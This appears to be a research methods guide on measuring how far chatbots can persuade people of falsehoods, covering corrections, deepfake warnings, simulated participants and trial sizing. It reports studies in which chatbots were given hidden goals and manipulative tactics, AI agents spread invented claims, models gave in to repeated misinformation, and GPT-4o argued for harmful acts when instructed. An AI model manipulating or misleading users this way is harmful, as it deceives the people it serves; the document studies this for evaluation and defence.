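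Direct and indirect questions sometimes agree. In *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) wrote two indirect questions for each of 40 common claims. For the myth that liars give themselves away through physical signs, one question asked what percentage of lies FBI detectives can catch by looking for such signs. Answers to the indirect questions correlated strongly with direct belief ratings (between 0.67 and 0.80). The claims were simple statements, and answers to the two kinds of question may differ more when a falsehood explains an event.

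Indirect questions should come before direct ones, because a direct question repeats the claim and may remind people of the correction. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) used this order in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* and made the indirect questions their main measure. They point out that asking people to rate a claim exposes them to it, so a direct rating can't show what they would think if they had never heard it.

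Evaluators can ask indirect questions in an open or a closed form. Open questions don't suggest an answer, but someone has to code the replies, and participants dislike typing them. When Connor Desai and Reimers ran both forms online, the open version took a median of 11 minutes and the closed one 9. In their later experiments, many of the people who dropped out did so when they reached questions that required typing.

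Closed questions were also better at detecting the effect of a correction. In the larger pair of experiments, with about 160 people in each, a plain correction significantly reduced use of the falsehood on the closed questions but not on the open ones. But a list of possible answers shows the falsehood to people who might not have thought of it. A reasonable compromise is to start with one or two open questions, continue with closed ones, and finish with the direct belief rating.

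### Can a correction make things worse?

Some researchers have worried that a correction could spread the falsehood it denies. The main evidence was an unpublished experiment with a flyer on myths and facts about flu vaccines. Half an hour after reading it, people mistook 15% of the myths for facts, and they viewed the vaccine less favourably than people who had not seen the flyer.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find this backfire effect. Ecker and colleagues looked for it under conditions that seemed most likely to produce it: claims that almost nobody had heard, fact-checks that gave no explanation, and a week's delay before the test. Across three experiments with 1,718 people in total, those who saw only the correction were no more likely to believe the falsehoods than those who saw nothing.

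Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, got the same result with short news stories. In one, a football club's chairman denied that a player had missed a match because of a failed drug test. Readers who saw the denial without the original rumour relied on the rumour no more than readers who saw neither, whether the researchers tested them at once or a week later. In a third experiment, the researchers chose stories meant to make readers doubt the correction, and the results were mixed.

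This exception matters for persuasion evaluations because participants who learn that a study's chatbot has just misled them have some reason to doubt what the researchers tell them next. The team should ask participants whether they believed the correction and give them an outside source they can check.

### How corrections fade

Swire and colleagues measured how long a correction lasts. They had 93 students rate their belief in 20 myths and 20 true statements from 0 to 10, then told them which were which. Belief in the myths averaged 6.0 at first, fell sharply after the corrections and was still low half an hour later, but it had risen again among students tested after a week. Belief in the true statements rose and stayed up for the week.

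This difference is some of the best evidence for the familiarity explanation. Familiarity makes both true statements and myths seem right, so people who have forgotten the explanations they were given will tend to keep accepting the true statements and go back to believing the myths. If they had forgotten the whole session, belief in the true statements should have fallen back too.

A second experiment followed 109 adults over 50 for up to three weeks. Belief in the myths had again partly recovered after one week, and between the first and third weeks people became less accurate about both myths and true statements. Average belief in the myths stayed below its starting level. Corrections that explained why a myth was wrong lasted better than ones that only labelled it false, though at the longer delays this advantage did not hold for people aged 65 and over.

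Outside the laboratory, the effects of corrections can disappear faster. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (Horvath, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) tested a fact-check during the 2017 British election campaign of a prominent claim that EU migrants had put the health service under unprecedented pressure. Among 1,841 people, the fact-check shifted belief by 0.19 to 0.30 points on a five-point scale, depending on which source the researchers attributed it to. An average of 16 days later, the differences from the control group were between −0.02 and 0.06, and none was significant. The campaign continued for much of that time, so many participants may have heard the claim again.

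Belief in plausible falsehoods could be especially likely to return after a correction, because someone who has forgotten the correction will judge the claim by how likely it sounds. But Swire and colleagues chose myths that people already found at least moderately believable, so their experiments can't show whether belief in absurd claims returns less. A team that uses several plausibility bands could find out by measuring belief in the claims from each band again after a week.

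### Labelled deepfakes

Recent experiments have tested whether people can disregard an AI-generated video when they know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to a bribe. Participants then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

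| Group in the second experiment | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Control (noise covered the confession) | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, warned that this video was fake | 0.62 |

The deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points compared with the control group when viewers got no warning, and still raised it by 0.91 points, more than a third as much, when they got one. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the remaining effect. In the first experiment, 52 people received the warning and agreed that the video was fake, yet just over half of them still judged the man guilty because of what he said in it.

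Another possible reason, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the official was fictional anyway. Some participants may have answered the guilt question as they would about a character in a film, whom viewers don't consider innocent just because an actor is playing him.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments with 1,250 people each. The deepfake showed a witness accusing a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced the video's effect on guilt ratings but did not remove it. Combining the warning with a voiceover saying that the witness had fraud convictions still only halved the effect. However, the warning described the content as "likely to be false", so participants could reasonably have remained a little suspicious of the politician.

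A warning before a message and a correction after it may work better together. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a misleading AI-written article. A general warning about AI errors was not enough by itself, but combined with a later correction, it eliminated the article's effect on people's reasoning.

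None of the deepfake experiments had a group that received only the warning. In the hit-and-run experiments, the control group had never heard anyone accuse the politician. If they had read that somebody had faked a video of a witness accusing him, their guilt ratings might have risen too. Without a warning-only group, we can't tell how much of the remaining effect came from watching the video and how much came from learning that an accusation existed.

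### The four-group design

To measure what is left of a falsehood, a team needs to know what people would believe if they had seen the correction and nothing else. It can find out by randomly assigning participants to four groups. Suppose the claim is that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and average belief afterwards looks like this:

| Group | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Neither message | 40 |
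| Falsehood only | 54 |
| Correction only | 30 |
| Both, falsehood first | 36 |

A team that had only before-and-after ratings from the last group would see belief start at about 40, rise to 54 and end at 36. Since 36 is below 40, the team would report that the correction had wiped out the falsehood. But people who read the correction without the falsehood ended at 30. The remaining difference is the residual influence:

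$$\text{residual influence} = \text{both} - \text{correction only} = 36 - 30 = 6$$

The falsehood raised belief by 14 points in people who got no correction and by 6 points in people who did, so 6 of the 14 points remained after the correction. The before-and-after ratings don't show this because many people half believed the claim before the study began, and the correction lowered that earlier belief along with the new one.

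Many experiments on the continued influence effect instead compare the "both" group with the "neither" group. In the knuckle example, this comparison would give −4 and miss the residual influence. In an invented story, it can overstate that influence, because people have no earlier belief about the closet for a correction to lower, but the correction can introduce the idea of paint and gas. In the two experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers that included a correction-only group, the "both" group did not differ significantly from it, so there was no clear residual influence by the definition above.

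Laurent and colleagues instead argue that if the two groups in those experiments don't differ, the correction may simply have worked, perhaps because participants had to spend at least ten seconds on each message. That is a fair reason not to call the result a continued influence effect, but not a reason to drop the comparison, which is meant to show when a correction has worked. The "neither" group is still useful because it shows whether participants leave the study believing the claim more than if they had never taken part, which will matter more to an ethics board than residual influence.

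### The corrective conversation in the conspiracy experiments

These comparisons give different results for the debriefing by Costello and colleagues, in which a second AI rebutted what the first had said. In their first study, belief ended 5.8 points below its starting level, so the comparison with that level suggests that the debriefing removed the misleading chatbot's whole effect. In participants whose chatbot had argued against the theory from the start, belief fell by 12.1 points. If a correction with no earlier falsehood would lower belief by the same amount, then 6.3 points of the misleading chatbot's 13.6-point effect, or nearly half, survived the debriefing.

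This is only suggestive, because the two conversations differed in other ways besides what came before them. The correcting AI worked through the first chatbot's false claims, while the debunking chatbot could concentrate on the participant's own reasons for believing the theory. People in the debriefing had also just read that the study might have misled them, and were having their second conversation. Any of these differences could account for some of the 6.3 points.

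A true correction-only group would need the same correcting AI, with the same instructions, talking to people nobody had misled. The AI would have no transcript to rebut, but the team could give it one from another participant who had discussed the same theory. The AI could introduce each claim with "some people argue that" so the participant wouldn't wonder what they had missed. A fixed written correction is simpler and makes it easy to show both groups identical text.

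### Running the follow-up

Testing again after one week, and after three weeks if the budget allows, would cover the period in which Swire and colleagues saw corrections fade. The falsehood-only group can't ethically go uncorrected for that long. The team can correct that group right after its first ratings and follow the other three over time, because the residual influence is calculated only from the two groups that see the correction.

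The correction-only group is just as important at the follow-up, because belief can rise without the falsehood regaining influence. Suppose that after three weeks, belief in the "both" group has risen from 36 to 43. If belief in the correction-only group has risen from 30 to 37, the residual influence is still 6 points, and the whole rise is due to the correction wearing off. If the correction-only group has stayed at 30, the residual influence has grown to 13 points, nearly as large as the original effect.

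The team should recruit all four groups at the same time and give the "neither" group something unrelated to read in the first session. In their first experiment, Ecker and colleagues recruited that group separately, for the final test only, while about a fifth of the people in the other groups didn't return after a week. People who return may be more conscientious than people who don't, and a group tested only once includes both kinds. The team should also check whether similar numbers return from each group, because people who feel foolish about having believed a chatbot may be less willing to return.

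The wording of the correction affects all of these results. Participants deserve to know that the chatbot had instructions to mislead them, but telling them this may do little to change what they believe about the claim. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, told some readers of the warehouse story that the false report was a lie and others that it was an honest mistake. Neither explanation clearly improved on just stating that the report was false.

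A better correction names the claim, says that it is false and gives people a true explanation to replace it. For knuckles, it could explain that the crack comes from gas in the fluid around the joint, not from bones grinding together. The team might also have the original chatbot deliver the correction, since Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the falsehood. It is unclear whether this holds for chatbots. A team could test it by randomly assigning half of its participants to get the correction from the chatbot that misled them and half from a different one.

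## When simulated people can stand in for human participants

A human trial with pretests, several groups and a follow-up is slow and expensive, and it means deliberately misleading people. Many researchers therefore replace some or all participants with language models. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million sets of credibility ratings from simulated Americans. They also paid real participants $7.50 each to rate 20 claims. At that rate, 5.7 million ratings would have cost about $2.1 million.

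Simulation also avoids some ethical problems, because no real participant is left believing something false. One of their tests used 2,000 false claims, which they judged to be too much deliberately persuasive falsehood to show to people. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) cites an undisclosed persuasion experiment on a Reddit forum that raised severe ethical concerns even though it left out the most dangerous topics.

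Whether a model can stand in for human participants depends on the task. It can play the person being persuaded, predict how far a real person's belief will change, or judge whether a transcript contains an attempt to persuade. The first two are harder because the model must respond as people do, whereas judging a transcript only requires reading it roughly as a careful human coder would.

### Predicting how far beliefs will move

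Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of prediction so far in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They recruited 1,035 adults in the US and the UK. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, rated a related statement from 0 to 100, exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o, and then rated the statement again.

The researchers randomly assigned people to six versions of the chatbot. Four versions had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The goal was either harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, or meant to benefit the user. The other two had no hidden goal. Three of the six versions also used personal information about the participant.

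Four models then predicted each person's second rating from the transcript, the statement and the first rating. In the table, the correlation is between predicted and actual changes, the average error ignores direction, and a positive bias means the model predicted that beliefs would rise more than they did.

| Model | Correlation | Average error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 points | −1.3 |
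| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 16.6 points | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 points | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 points | −0.1 |

The correlations show that the models' predictions contained some real information, but the errors were large. Predicting "no change" for every participant would have given an average error of just under 16 points, because that is how far ratings moved on average, counting movement in either direction. Only GPT-4o did noticeably better than that. Some of the error is unavoidable, since people's ratings waver from one survey to the next. Adding participants' demographics and personality scores clearly helped only DeepSeek.

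The biases were small and differed in direction between models, so no single correction would fix every model. Like a demand effect, a bias of 2 or 3 points matters mainly for absurd claims.

The models in this benchmark also read what real participants had typed during the conversation, and a reply such as "I hadn't thought of that" is a strong hint about the outcome. So the results don't show that a model could forecast a trial before anyone has recruited participants. The statements were also mostly matters of opinion, such as whether overworking can improve life outcomes, so the study can't show whether predictions are equally good for plausible and absurd falsehoods.

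Shen and colleagues also ran several published manipulation detectors on the same conversations. Only one detector score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the belief change, and the correlation was weak (0.14). Google DeepMind's counts of manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict success either.

### Models that play the participant

Without real people, a team has to simulate participants' starting beliefs as well as how those beliefs change. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 UK participants who had read Reddit comments on three topics. Each model answered as each participant, using a profile of that person's demographics and personality.

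When given a participant's real starting position, five of the six models had no systematic bias in either direction. When they had to generate the starting position, none faithfully reproduced how people's positions changed. The simulated participants were too often neutral, and they changed position more often than people did but by smaller amounts. None of the models could rank the comments by how convincing people found them.

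An average can hide the difference between many small shifts and a few large ones. Suppose 10 out of 100 people in a real trial move by 40 points each and the rest don't move, while 80 out of 100 simulated people move by 5 points each. The average shift is 4 points in both, but only the real trial has people who moved far enough that they may now act on a false belief.

The failure to simulate people's starting beliefs is a particular problem for persuasion evaluations, because a claim's plausibility depends on those beliefs. A model's training data probably includes many articles explaining that knuckle-cracking doesn't cause arthritis, while many people have heard only the myth. An evaluator who asked models to sort claims into plausibility bands could easily put the arthritis claim in the wrong band.

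#### Simulated and real readers of the same claims

Guo and colleagues asked simulated and real readers to rate how believable claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. For the simulated readers, they built personas from real Americans' answers to more than 500 survey questions and had GPT-4o-mini answer as 50 of them. The personas rated 280 claims, including 240 false ones that were all AI-generated. In a separate group of 749 US adults, each person rated 20 claims from a random sample of the 280.

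Before rating the claims, some readers got a briefing on the persuasion strategies common in misinformation, a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false, or both. Others got either a prompt to think about accuracy or nothing. The table shows how much more believable readers found the true claims than the false ones.

| Briefing | Personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 2.05 |
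| Accuracy prompt | 0.77 | 2.17 |
| Reminder only | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Strategies only | 1.61 | 2.15 |
| Strategies and reminder | 2.06 | 2.28 |

The combined briefing ranked first for both groups. But it widened the gap by 1.29 points for the personas and by only 0.23 for people, and the result for people was not statistically significant. Their 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.58, so even its upper end is less than half the simulated effect.

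Part of the difference may come from what the human participants already knew. The claims were about events after October 2023, when GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, and people had had time to hear about them before taking part in July 2026. On claims that people said were unfamiliar, the briefing's effect was larger, at 0.42 points, but still about a third of its effect on the personas.

The simulated result had a narrow confidence interval, from 1.23 to 1.34. This interval measures only how much the answers vary across personas when one model plays them all. It doesn't account for the possibility that the model responds differently from people, so adding personas would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the human result.

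Using a second model can at least reveal some of this uncertainty. For claims that each model labeled as ones it had no factual basis to judge, the strategies-only briefing widened GPT-4o-mini's gap from 0.28 to 1.30 points but narrowed Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.88 to 0.44. A team that used only one of these models would have had no sign that the direction of the effect depended on the model.

The 5.7 million sets of ratings came from a larger exercise with 2,058 personas. The personas rated the believability of AI-written false claims at 2.68 on average when the writing model had no special guidance, and at 2.94 when it was given the strategies that misinformation commonly combines. Guo and colleagues used only simulated readers to compare briefings on these claims, and they say the results concern machine evaluators. Because the personas overstated the effect of the briefing so much, a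 rise of 0.26 points in their ratings is weak evidence about people.

### False beliefs among AI agents

Some experiments test AI models as an audience in their own right. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 540 false claims and introduced each one into a small network of AI agents. One agent had instructions to promote the claim, and five others had no assigned position. Over ten rounds, the agents exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a simulated web. The promoter published articles there, as did any agent that came to accept the claim.

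The table shows how many of the five unassigned agents accepted the claims, averaged over four of the ten models tested, all from the Qwen family.

| Plausibility | Subject of an example claim | Asked directly | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly plausible | A new smart wristband | 2.4% | 97.8% |
| Moderately plausible | A secret Amazon project | 1.3% | 96.0% |
| Implausible | A 20,000-year-old electronic computer | 0.4% | 83.9% |
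| Impossible | The largest prime number | 0.0% | 82.4% |

Acceptance fell as claims became less plausible, as one might expect of people, but it was still surprisingly high for impossible claims, at 82.4%. In Lacassagne and colleagues' experiment, people still firmly rejected absurd statements after reading them five times. The comparison is loose because that experiment gave people no arguments or articles. Still, a team that used these agents in place of people would conclude that absurd claims persuade almost as well as ordinary ones, and that it hardly matters which claims an evaluation uses.

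There are other reasons not to apply the percentages to people. The researchers assigned the plausibility levels themselves, without human raters. They also removed candidate claims that a small Qwen model accepted unaided, which helps explain the low starting figures. The result also depends on the model, with average acceptance across all claims at 35% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 50% for GPT-5.5.

Much of the effect came from search results. With one of the Qwen models, 85.0% of agents accepted the claims when they could only search the web, compared with 27.5% when they could only talk to each other, which is closer to a chatbot trial. The simulated web began with background pages that never mentioned the invented products or people, so the first articles an agent found about those products or people all supported the claim.

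Acceptance barely changed in the five rounds after the promoter stopped taking part. This resembles the continued influence of misinformation in people, but nobody had corrected the claim. The agents also still had their notes and the published articles, whereas people forget. When the researchers sent every agent a correction, acceptance fell from 84.4% to 27.8%.

The study does matter for people who rely on AI agents for advice. In a follow-up task, each agent had to recommend three items, and the invented one appeared in 13% to 76% of answers, depending on the model and whether it could search again. A user might look for a wristband that doesn't exist, but the study didn't test whether users would believe the recommendation.

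#### Repeating a falsehood to a chatbot

University of Arizona News describes a related study in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. Researchers repeated false statements to seven models during long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven models, which are now old, were more susceptible on obscure topics.

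The study didn't test people, so it doesn't show that this is the illusory truth effect, though the two may look similar. Topics that are obscure to a model aren't necessarily obscure to a person. A model may have been trained on thousands of pages about a medieval dynasty that most people have never heard of, and on almost nothing about a village whose residents know its history well.

The study also shows that it can be hard to tell what a simulated participant "believes". Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so a final rating would depend on when the conversation stopped. DeepSeek-R1 scored as the most persuadable, largely because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably. Evaluators who use simulated participants should repeat each conversation several times and read some of the answers.

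### Judging whether a model tried to persuade

A model's willingness to persuade is easier to study without human participants, because the study measures the model's behavior, not its audience's. Kowal and colleagues built the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) for this purpose, with 600 topics ranging from harmless facts to clearly harmful acts. APE instructs the model under test to persuade a user of a statement, and GPT-4o plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100. After each of three rounds, another model judges whether the latest message was an attempt to persuade, and a separate check identifies refusals.

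APE counts an attempt "regardless of the attempt's success" and doesn't report the simulated user's belief. This is sensible, because a simulated user changing their mind would be poor evidence that a real user would change theirs. An argument that fails on one person might also work on another.

But a high score doesn't mean a model is persuasive, since a clumsy attempt counts as much as a skilled one. Suppose one model tries to persuade in 90% of conversations and shifts belief by 1 point per attempt, while another tries in 30% and shifts belief by 15 points per attempt. The first has three times the attempt rate, but its average effect over all conversations is 0.9 points, compared with 4.5 for the second.

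Researchers can use simulated users to test persuasion on topics that no ethics board would allow in a human trial. On 100 clearly harmful topics, GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated user in 59 cases, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Because the model had instructions to persuade, this tests deliberate misuse, not unprompted manipulation.

Three researchers labelled a sample of messages to check the judge. The judge's labels matched the researchers' majority label 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was weaker for harmless facts (0.49), and the researchers hardly agreed with one another on these (0.15), perhaps because explaining a fact can look much like arguing for it.

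The judge was much worse at grading how strongly a message tried to persuade. On a 100-point scale, its score matched the strength requested of the persuader only 2% of the time. Exact matches are hard to achieve on such a fine scale, but the judge also kept choosing certain values, such as 85, regardless of the true strength. (Google DeepMind's judge of manipulative tactics had similar trouble with difficult examples.) A team should therefore ask an AI judge for a yes-or-no answer rather than a score.

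The choice of judge made a moderate difference. Five models that read the same GPT-4o conversations on harmful topics found attempts to persuade in 56% to 65% of them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, the persuader's refusal rate fell from 28% to 19%. With about 100 topics, the drop could be chance, but it is a reason to try more than one simulated user.

### A rule for using models

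Evaluators can use models to screen claims and transcripts, but they should calibrate any simulated audience against human data in every plausibility band. They should never report a belief shift in simulated people as a shift in humans.

A model can flag claims that are ambiguously worded, nearly duplicate others or may turn out to be true. It shouldn't make the final decision about which claims are believable enough to test, because it may reject the ones that people fall for. To guard against this, the team can include a random sample of the rejected claims in the human pretest. A model can also flag transcripts in which the chatbot refused, conceded or changed sides, and human coders can check a sample of both the flagged and unflagged transcripts.

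Calibration means running the same claims and the same chatbot on simulated and real participants and comparing the results. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) follows this approach, giving models arguments that people had already read and comparing the models' judgements with changes of mind that those people had confirmed. For a persuasion evaluation, the results might look like this:

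| Band | Simulated shift | Human shift |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 points | 2 points |
| Moderate | 10 points | 14 points |
| High | 6 points | 7 points |

If the team had human data only for the moderate band, it might multiply every simulated shift by 1.4 and predict a shift of about 13 points in the low band, more than six times the real shift. The team should also check the correction on claims that weren't used to calculate it, and repeat the check whenever the chatbot or the simulating model changes.

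If simulated and human shifts agree reasonably well within a band, the team can use simulation to choose which new claims or prompts to test in a human trial. If they don't, simulation can't help measure efficacy in that band, however many personas the team runs. Any simulated figure in the final report should have "simulated" in its label and the model's name beside it, so that readers don't mistake personas for human participants.

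## Sizing the study: a worked design

A team planning a human trial has to decide how many people to recruit and how many claims to test. The trial in this example measures how far a chatbot can raise belief in false claims about Pellowick, a fictional English market town.

Using an invented town is safe because nobody's health or vote depends on what they believe about it. But the results may not apply to myths people have known since childhood. The chatbot also has no real evidence about Pellowick to cite, so the team gives it a page of invented background.

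### The choices

| Choice | In this design |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The trial tests deliberate misuse, so the chatbot has instructions to persuade. |
| Claims | The team uses 25 claims from the low band (baseline belief below 10 out of 100) and 25 from the moderate band (25 to 45). |
| Participants | Adults from one country each discuss a single claim. |
| AI group | The chatbot argues for the claim. |
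| Control group | The same model chats about cooking for about as long. |
| Immediate measure | Everyone rates the claim from 0 to 100 before and straight after the conversation. |
| Delayed measure | Everyone reads a correction, then rates the claim again a week later. |

Two bands and two kinds of conversation make four groups. The claims come in pairs, such as "A Pellowick baker once made a loaf 200 metres long" and the same claim with 200 kilometres. (A pretest has to confirm that each version lands in the intended band.)

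The four groups are the same size because that gives the most precise comparison. Hewitt and colleagues assigned 75% of their participants to policy conversations and 25% to the travel chat, which takes a third more people than an even split for the same precision. An uneven split makes more sense when several groups are compared with one control group. In their second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues planned to assign 1,000 people to each of eight persuasion strategies and 2,000 to the control group.

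### How many people

The calculation needs five inputs, and all of them are assumptions here:

- Ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points.
- First and second ratings have a correlation of 0.6.
- The smallest difference worth detecting is 3 points.
- The test is two-sided at the 5% level.
- The trial should have 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real 3-point difference four times out of five.

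The number of people per group is then

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 25^2 \times (1 - 0.6^2)}{3^2} \approx 697$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula includes $1 - 0.6^2$ because the first rating predicts 36% of the variation in the second, and the analysis can remove that part. Without a first rating, the trial would need about 1,089 people per group.

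That is enough to compare the chatbot with the control group in one band. Comparing the chatbot's effect between bands is harder because it involves subtracting one difference from another, and each has its own error. Detecting a 3-point difference in effect between the bands takes about 1,394 people in each of four groups, or 5,576 in total, which is four times the total for a single comparison.

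*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines drawn from several sciences, recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about the effects of AI. This would raise the required sample size from 697 to about 1,183. The guidelines haven't yet been piloted, but a developer who plans to base a release decision on one result has good reason to use the stricter threshold for the extra certainty.

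The team should replace the assumed inputs with figures from its pretest. Ratings in the low band will probably bunch near zero, so their standard deviation may be well under 25, which would make the trial more precise there than calculated.

### Why four claims aren't enough

The team wants to know how the chatbot does with claims like the one about the Pellowick baker, including claims that aren't in the study. A different set of claims would have given a different answer, but the calculation so far treats the ones in the study as the only ones that matter.

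Suppose the chatbot's true effect varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 4 points. The average over $k$ claims then has a claim-sampling error of

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{k}}$$

which is 2 points with 4 claims and 0.8 points with 25. Recruiting more people does nothing to reduce it. With 4 claims and an unlimited number of people, the chance of detecting a 3-point average effect would still be only about 32%.

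Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, work out this problem for many experimental designs. They show that when the number of stimuli is fixed, power often levels off well below 100% as participants are added. They cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

Ignoring the variation between claims also produces false positives. Suppose the chatbot's average effect over all possible Pellowick claims is zero, but it raises belief in some and lowers it in others, with the same standard deviation of 4 points. A team that tests 4 claims on 697 people per group, and analyses only the variation between people, would report a significant effect about 36% of the time instead of 5%.

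The table shows the smallest effects that different versions of the trial could detect with 80% power, counting both sources of error.

| People per group | Claims per band | Chatbot's effect in one band | Difference between bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 4 | 6.4 points | 9.0 points |
| 1,400 | 4 | 6.0 points | 8.5 points |
| 700 | 25 | 3.7 points | 5.3 points |
| 1,400 | 25 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
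| 1,400 | 50 | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |

Increasing the number of claims from 4 to 25 helps much more than doubling the number of people, which hardly helps a trial with 4 claims. The rows with 4 claims are also slightly too optimistic, because a proper test is stricter with so few claims. With 25 claims per band, no number of people would give 80% power to detect a 3-point difference between the bands.

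The Pellowick team settles for 1,400 people per group and 25 claims per band. This design can detect an effect of about 3 points within a band and a difference of about 4.4 points between bands. That should be enough, since the bell-curve model of repetition predicts a much larger gap between absurd and moderate claims.

The 4-point standard deviation is the least certain input. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the advantage of AI over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policy issues, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2. But champion debaters had picked all of those issues as good ones to argue, and invented claims could easily vary more.

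The team can analyze the data with a mixed model, which estimates the variation between people and between claims together. A simpler method is to calculate the chatbot's effect for each of the 25 claims in a band and treat those effects as 25 data points.

### Choosing the claims

More claims help only if they represent the kind of claim the team wants to draw conclusions about. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, reanalysed a well-known study in which supporters of Hillary Clinton told true headlines from false ones better than supporters of Donald Trump did. The study had used 24 headlines. He drew 500 random subsets of 16, keeping the original balance of true and false and of political slant, and the result was significant in only 49.2% of them. (Scores based on 16 headlines are also noisier than scores based on 24, so the choice of headlines may not explain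 all of this.)

To fix this, he defined a population of news items and sampled from it at random. He drew 40 items from about 775,000 on Google News and 40 from 710 that fact-checkers had reviewed, replacing any that were unsuitable, such as opinion pieces.

In *An Ecologically and Externally Valid Approach to Assessing Belief in Popular Misinformation*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues used an algorithm to pick popular articles within a day of publication. Participants rated the false ones as true 33.2% of the time, compared with about 22% in earlier studies. They also read full articles rather than headlines, so the selection method accounts for only part of the difference.

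Most researchers put less work into choosing their items. In *The news we use*, Webster, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 881 psychology studies that used fake news. The median study showed people 6 false items, 69.8% of the studies mentioned no pilot testing, and only 3.1% used items that someone had rated for plausibility.

There is no list of all possible false claims about Pellowick, so the team has to create the population it samples from. It first writes down a rule for generating claims, which is to take 100 subjects, such as bakers, bridges and clocks, and write a moderate and an absurd claim about each. If every claim needs 40 plausibility ratings and each rater judges 20 claims, the pretest takes 400 raters. The team then draws 25 subjects at random from those whose two claims were both rated within the intended plausibility ranges. It should do this before anyone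 sees how well the chatbot argues for the claims, because the team might otherwise be tempted to keep the ones that produce lively transcripts.

The team also shouldn't try to match the claims on everything. When Webster and colleagues selected items with similar ratings on three scales, they could use only about 25% of their original set. Closely matched claims also vary less, which increases power but narrows the range of claims the result applies to.

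#### A case for fewer claims

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disputes that stimuli need to be a large random sample. He argues that researchers should choose stimuli to rule out other explanations for an effect, and that five to ten can be more than enough in many situations. He cares less about the average effect than about whether the effect is similar across stimuli.

One of Simonsohn's examples is an experiment on whether people think it is more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if it was intentional. The average effect over 20 scenarios was clearly significant, but nearly half the scenarios showed no effect. The largest effect came from a scenario in which a man had cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to reveal this secret to get him help, which has little to do with punishing wrongdoing.

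This is a good argument when the aim is to find out *why* a chatbot persuades people. Ten carefully built pairs of claims could show that plausibility matters. But an efficacy figure describes a whole class of claims, so the team needs a sample of that class to estimate it. The team can still follow Simonsohn's advice and plot the effect for every claim. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), the paper behind his post, also proposes a form on which researchers disclose how they chose their stimuli.

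### When the chatbot refuses

In some AI-group conversations, the chatbot will refuse to persuade or will argue against the claim, as GPT-5.2 often did with conspiracy theories. The main result should still include everyone assigned to the AI group, because random assignment makes the whole group comparable with the control group.

The team should then report the compliant conversations separately, as an estimate of how persuasive the model is when it cooperates. Suppose the chatbot argues for the claim in 80% of low-band conversations and raises belief by 5 points in those, while refusals change nothing. The average across all low-band conversations is 4 points, and dividing by 0.8 gives the correct 5. If the chatbot instead debunks the claim in the other 20% and lowers belief by 3 points, the average is 3.4 points, and dividing by 0.8 gives 4.25, which understates the 5-point effect.

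Looking only at the compliant conversations avoids that error but can bias the comparison with the control group. The chatbot may refuse more often when a claim is especially silly or a participant is especially sceptical, and the control group still contains those claims and people. The team can correct for the difference in claims by comparing people only with control participants who rated the same claim. It can't fully correct for the difference in participants, so this should never be the main result.

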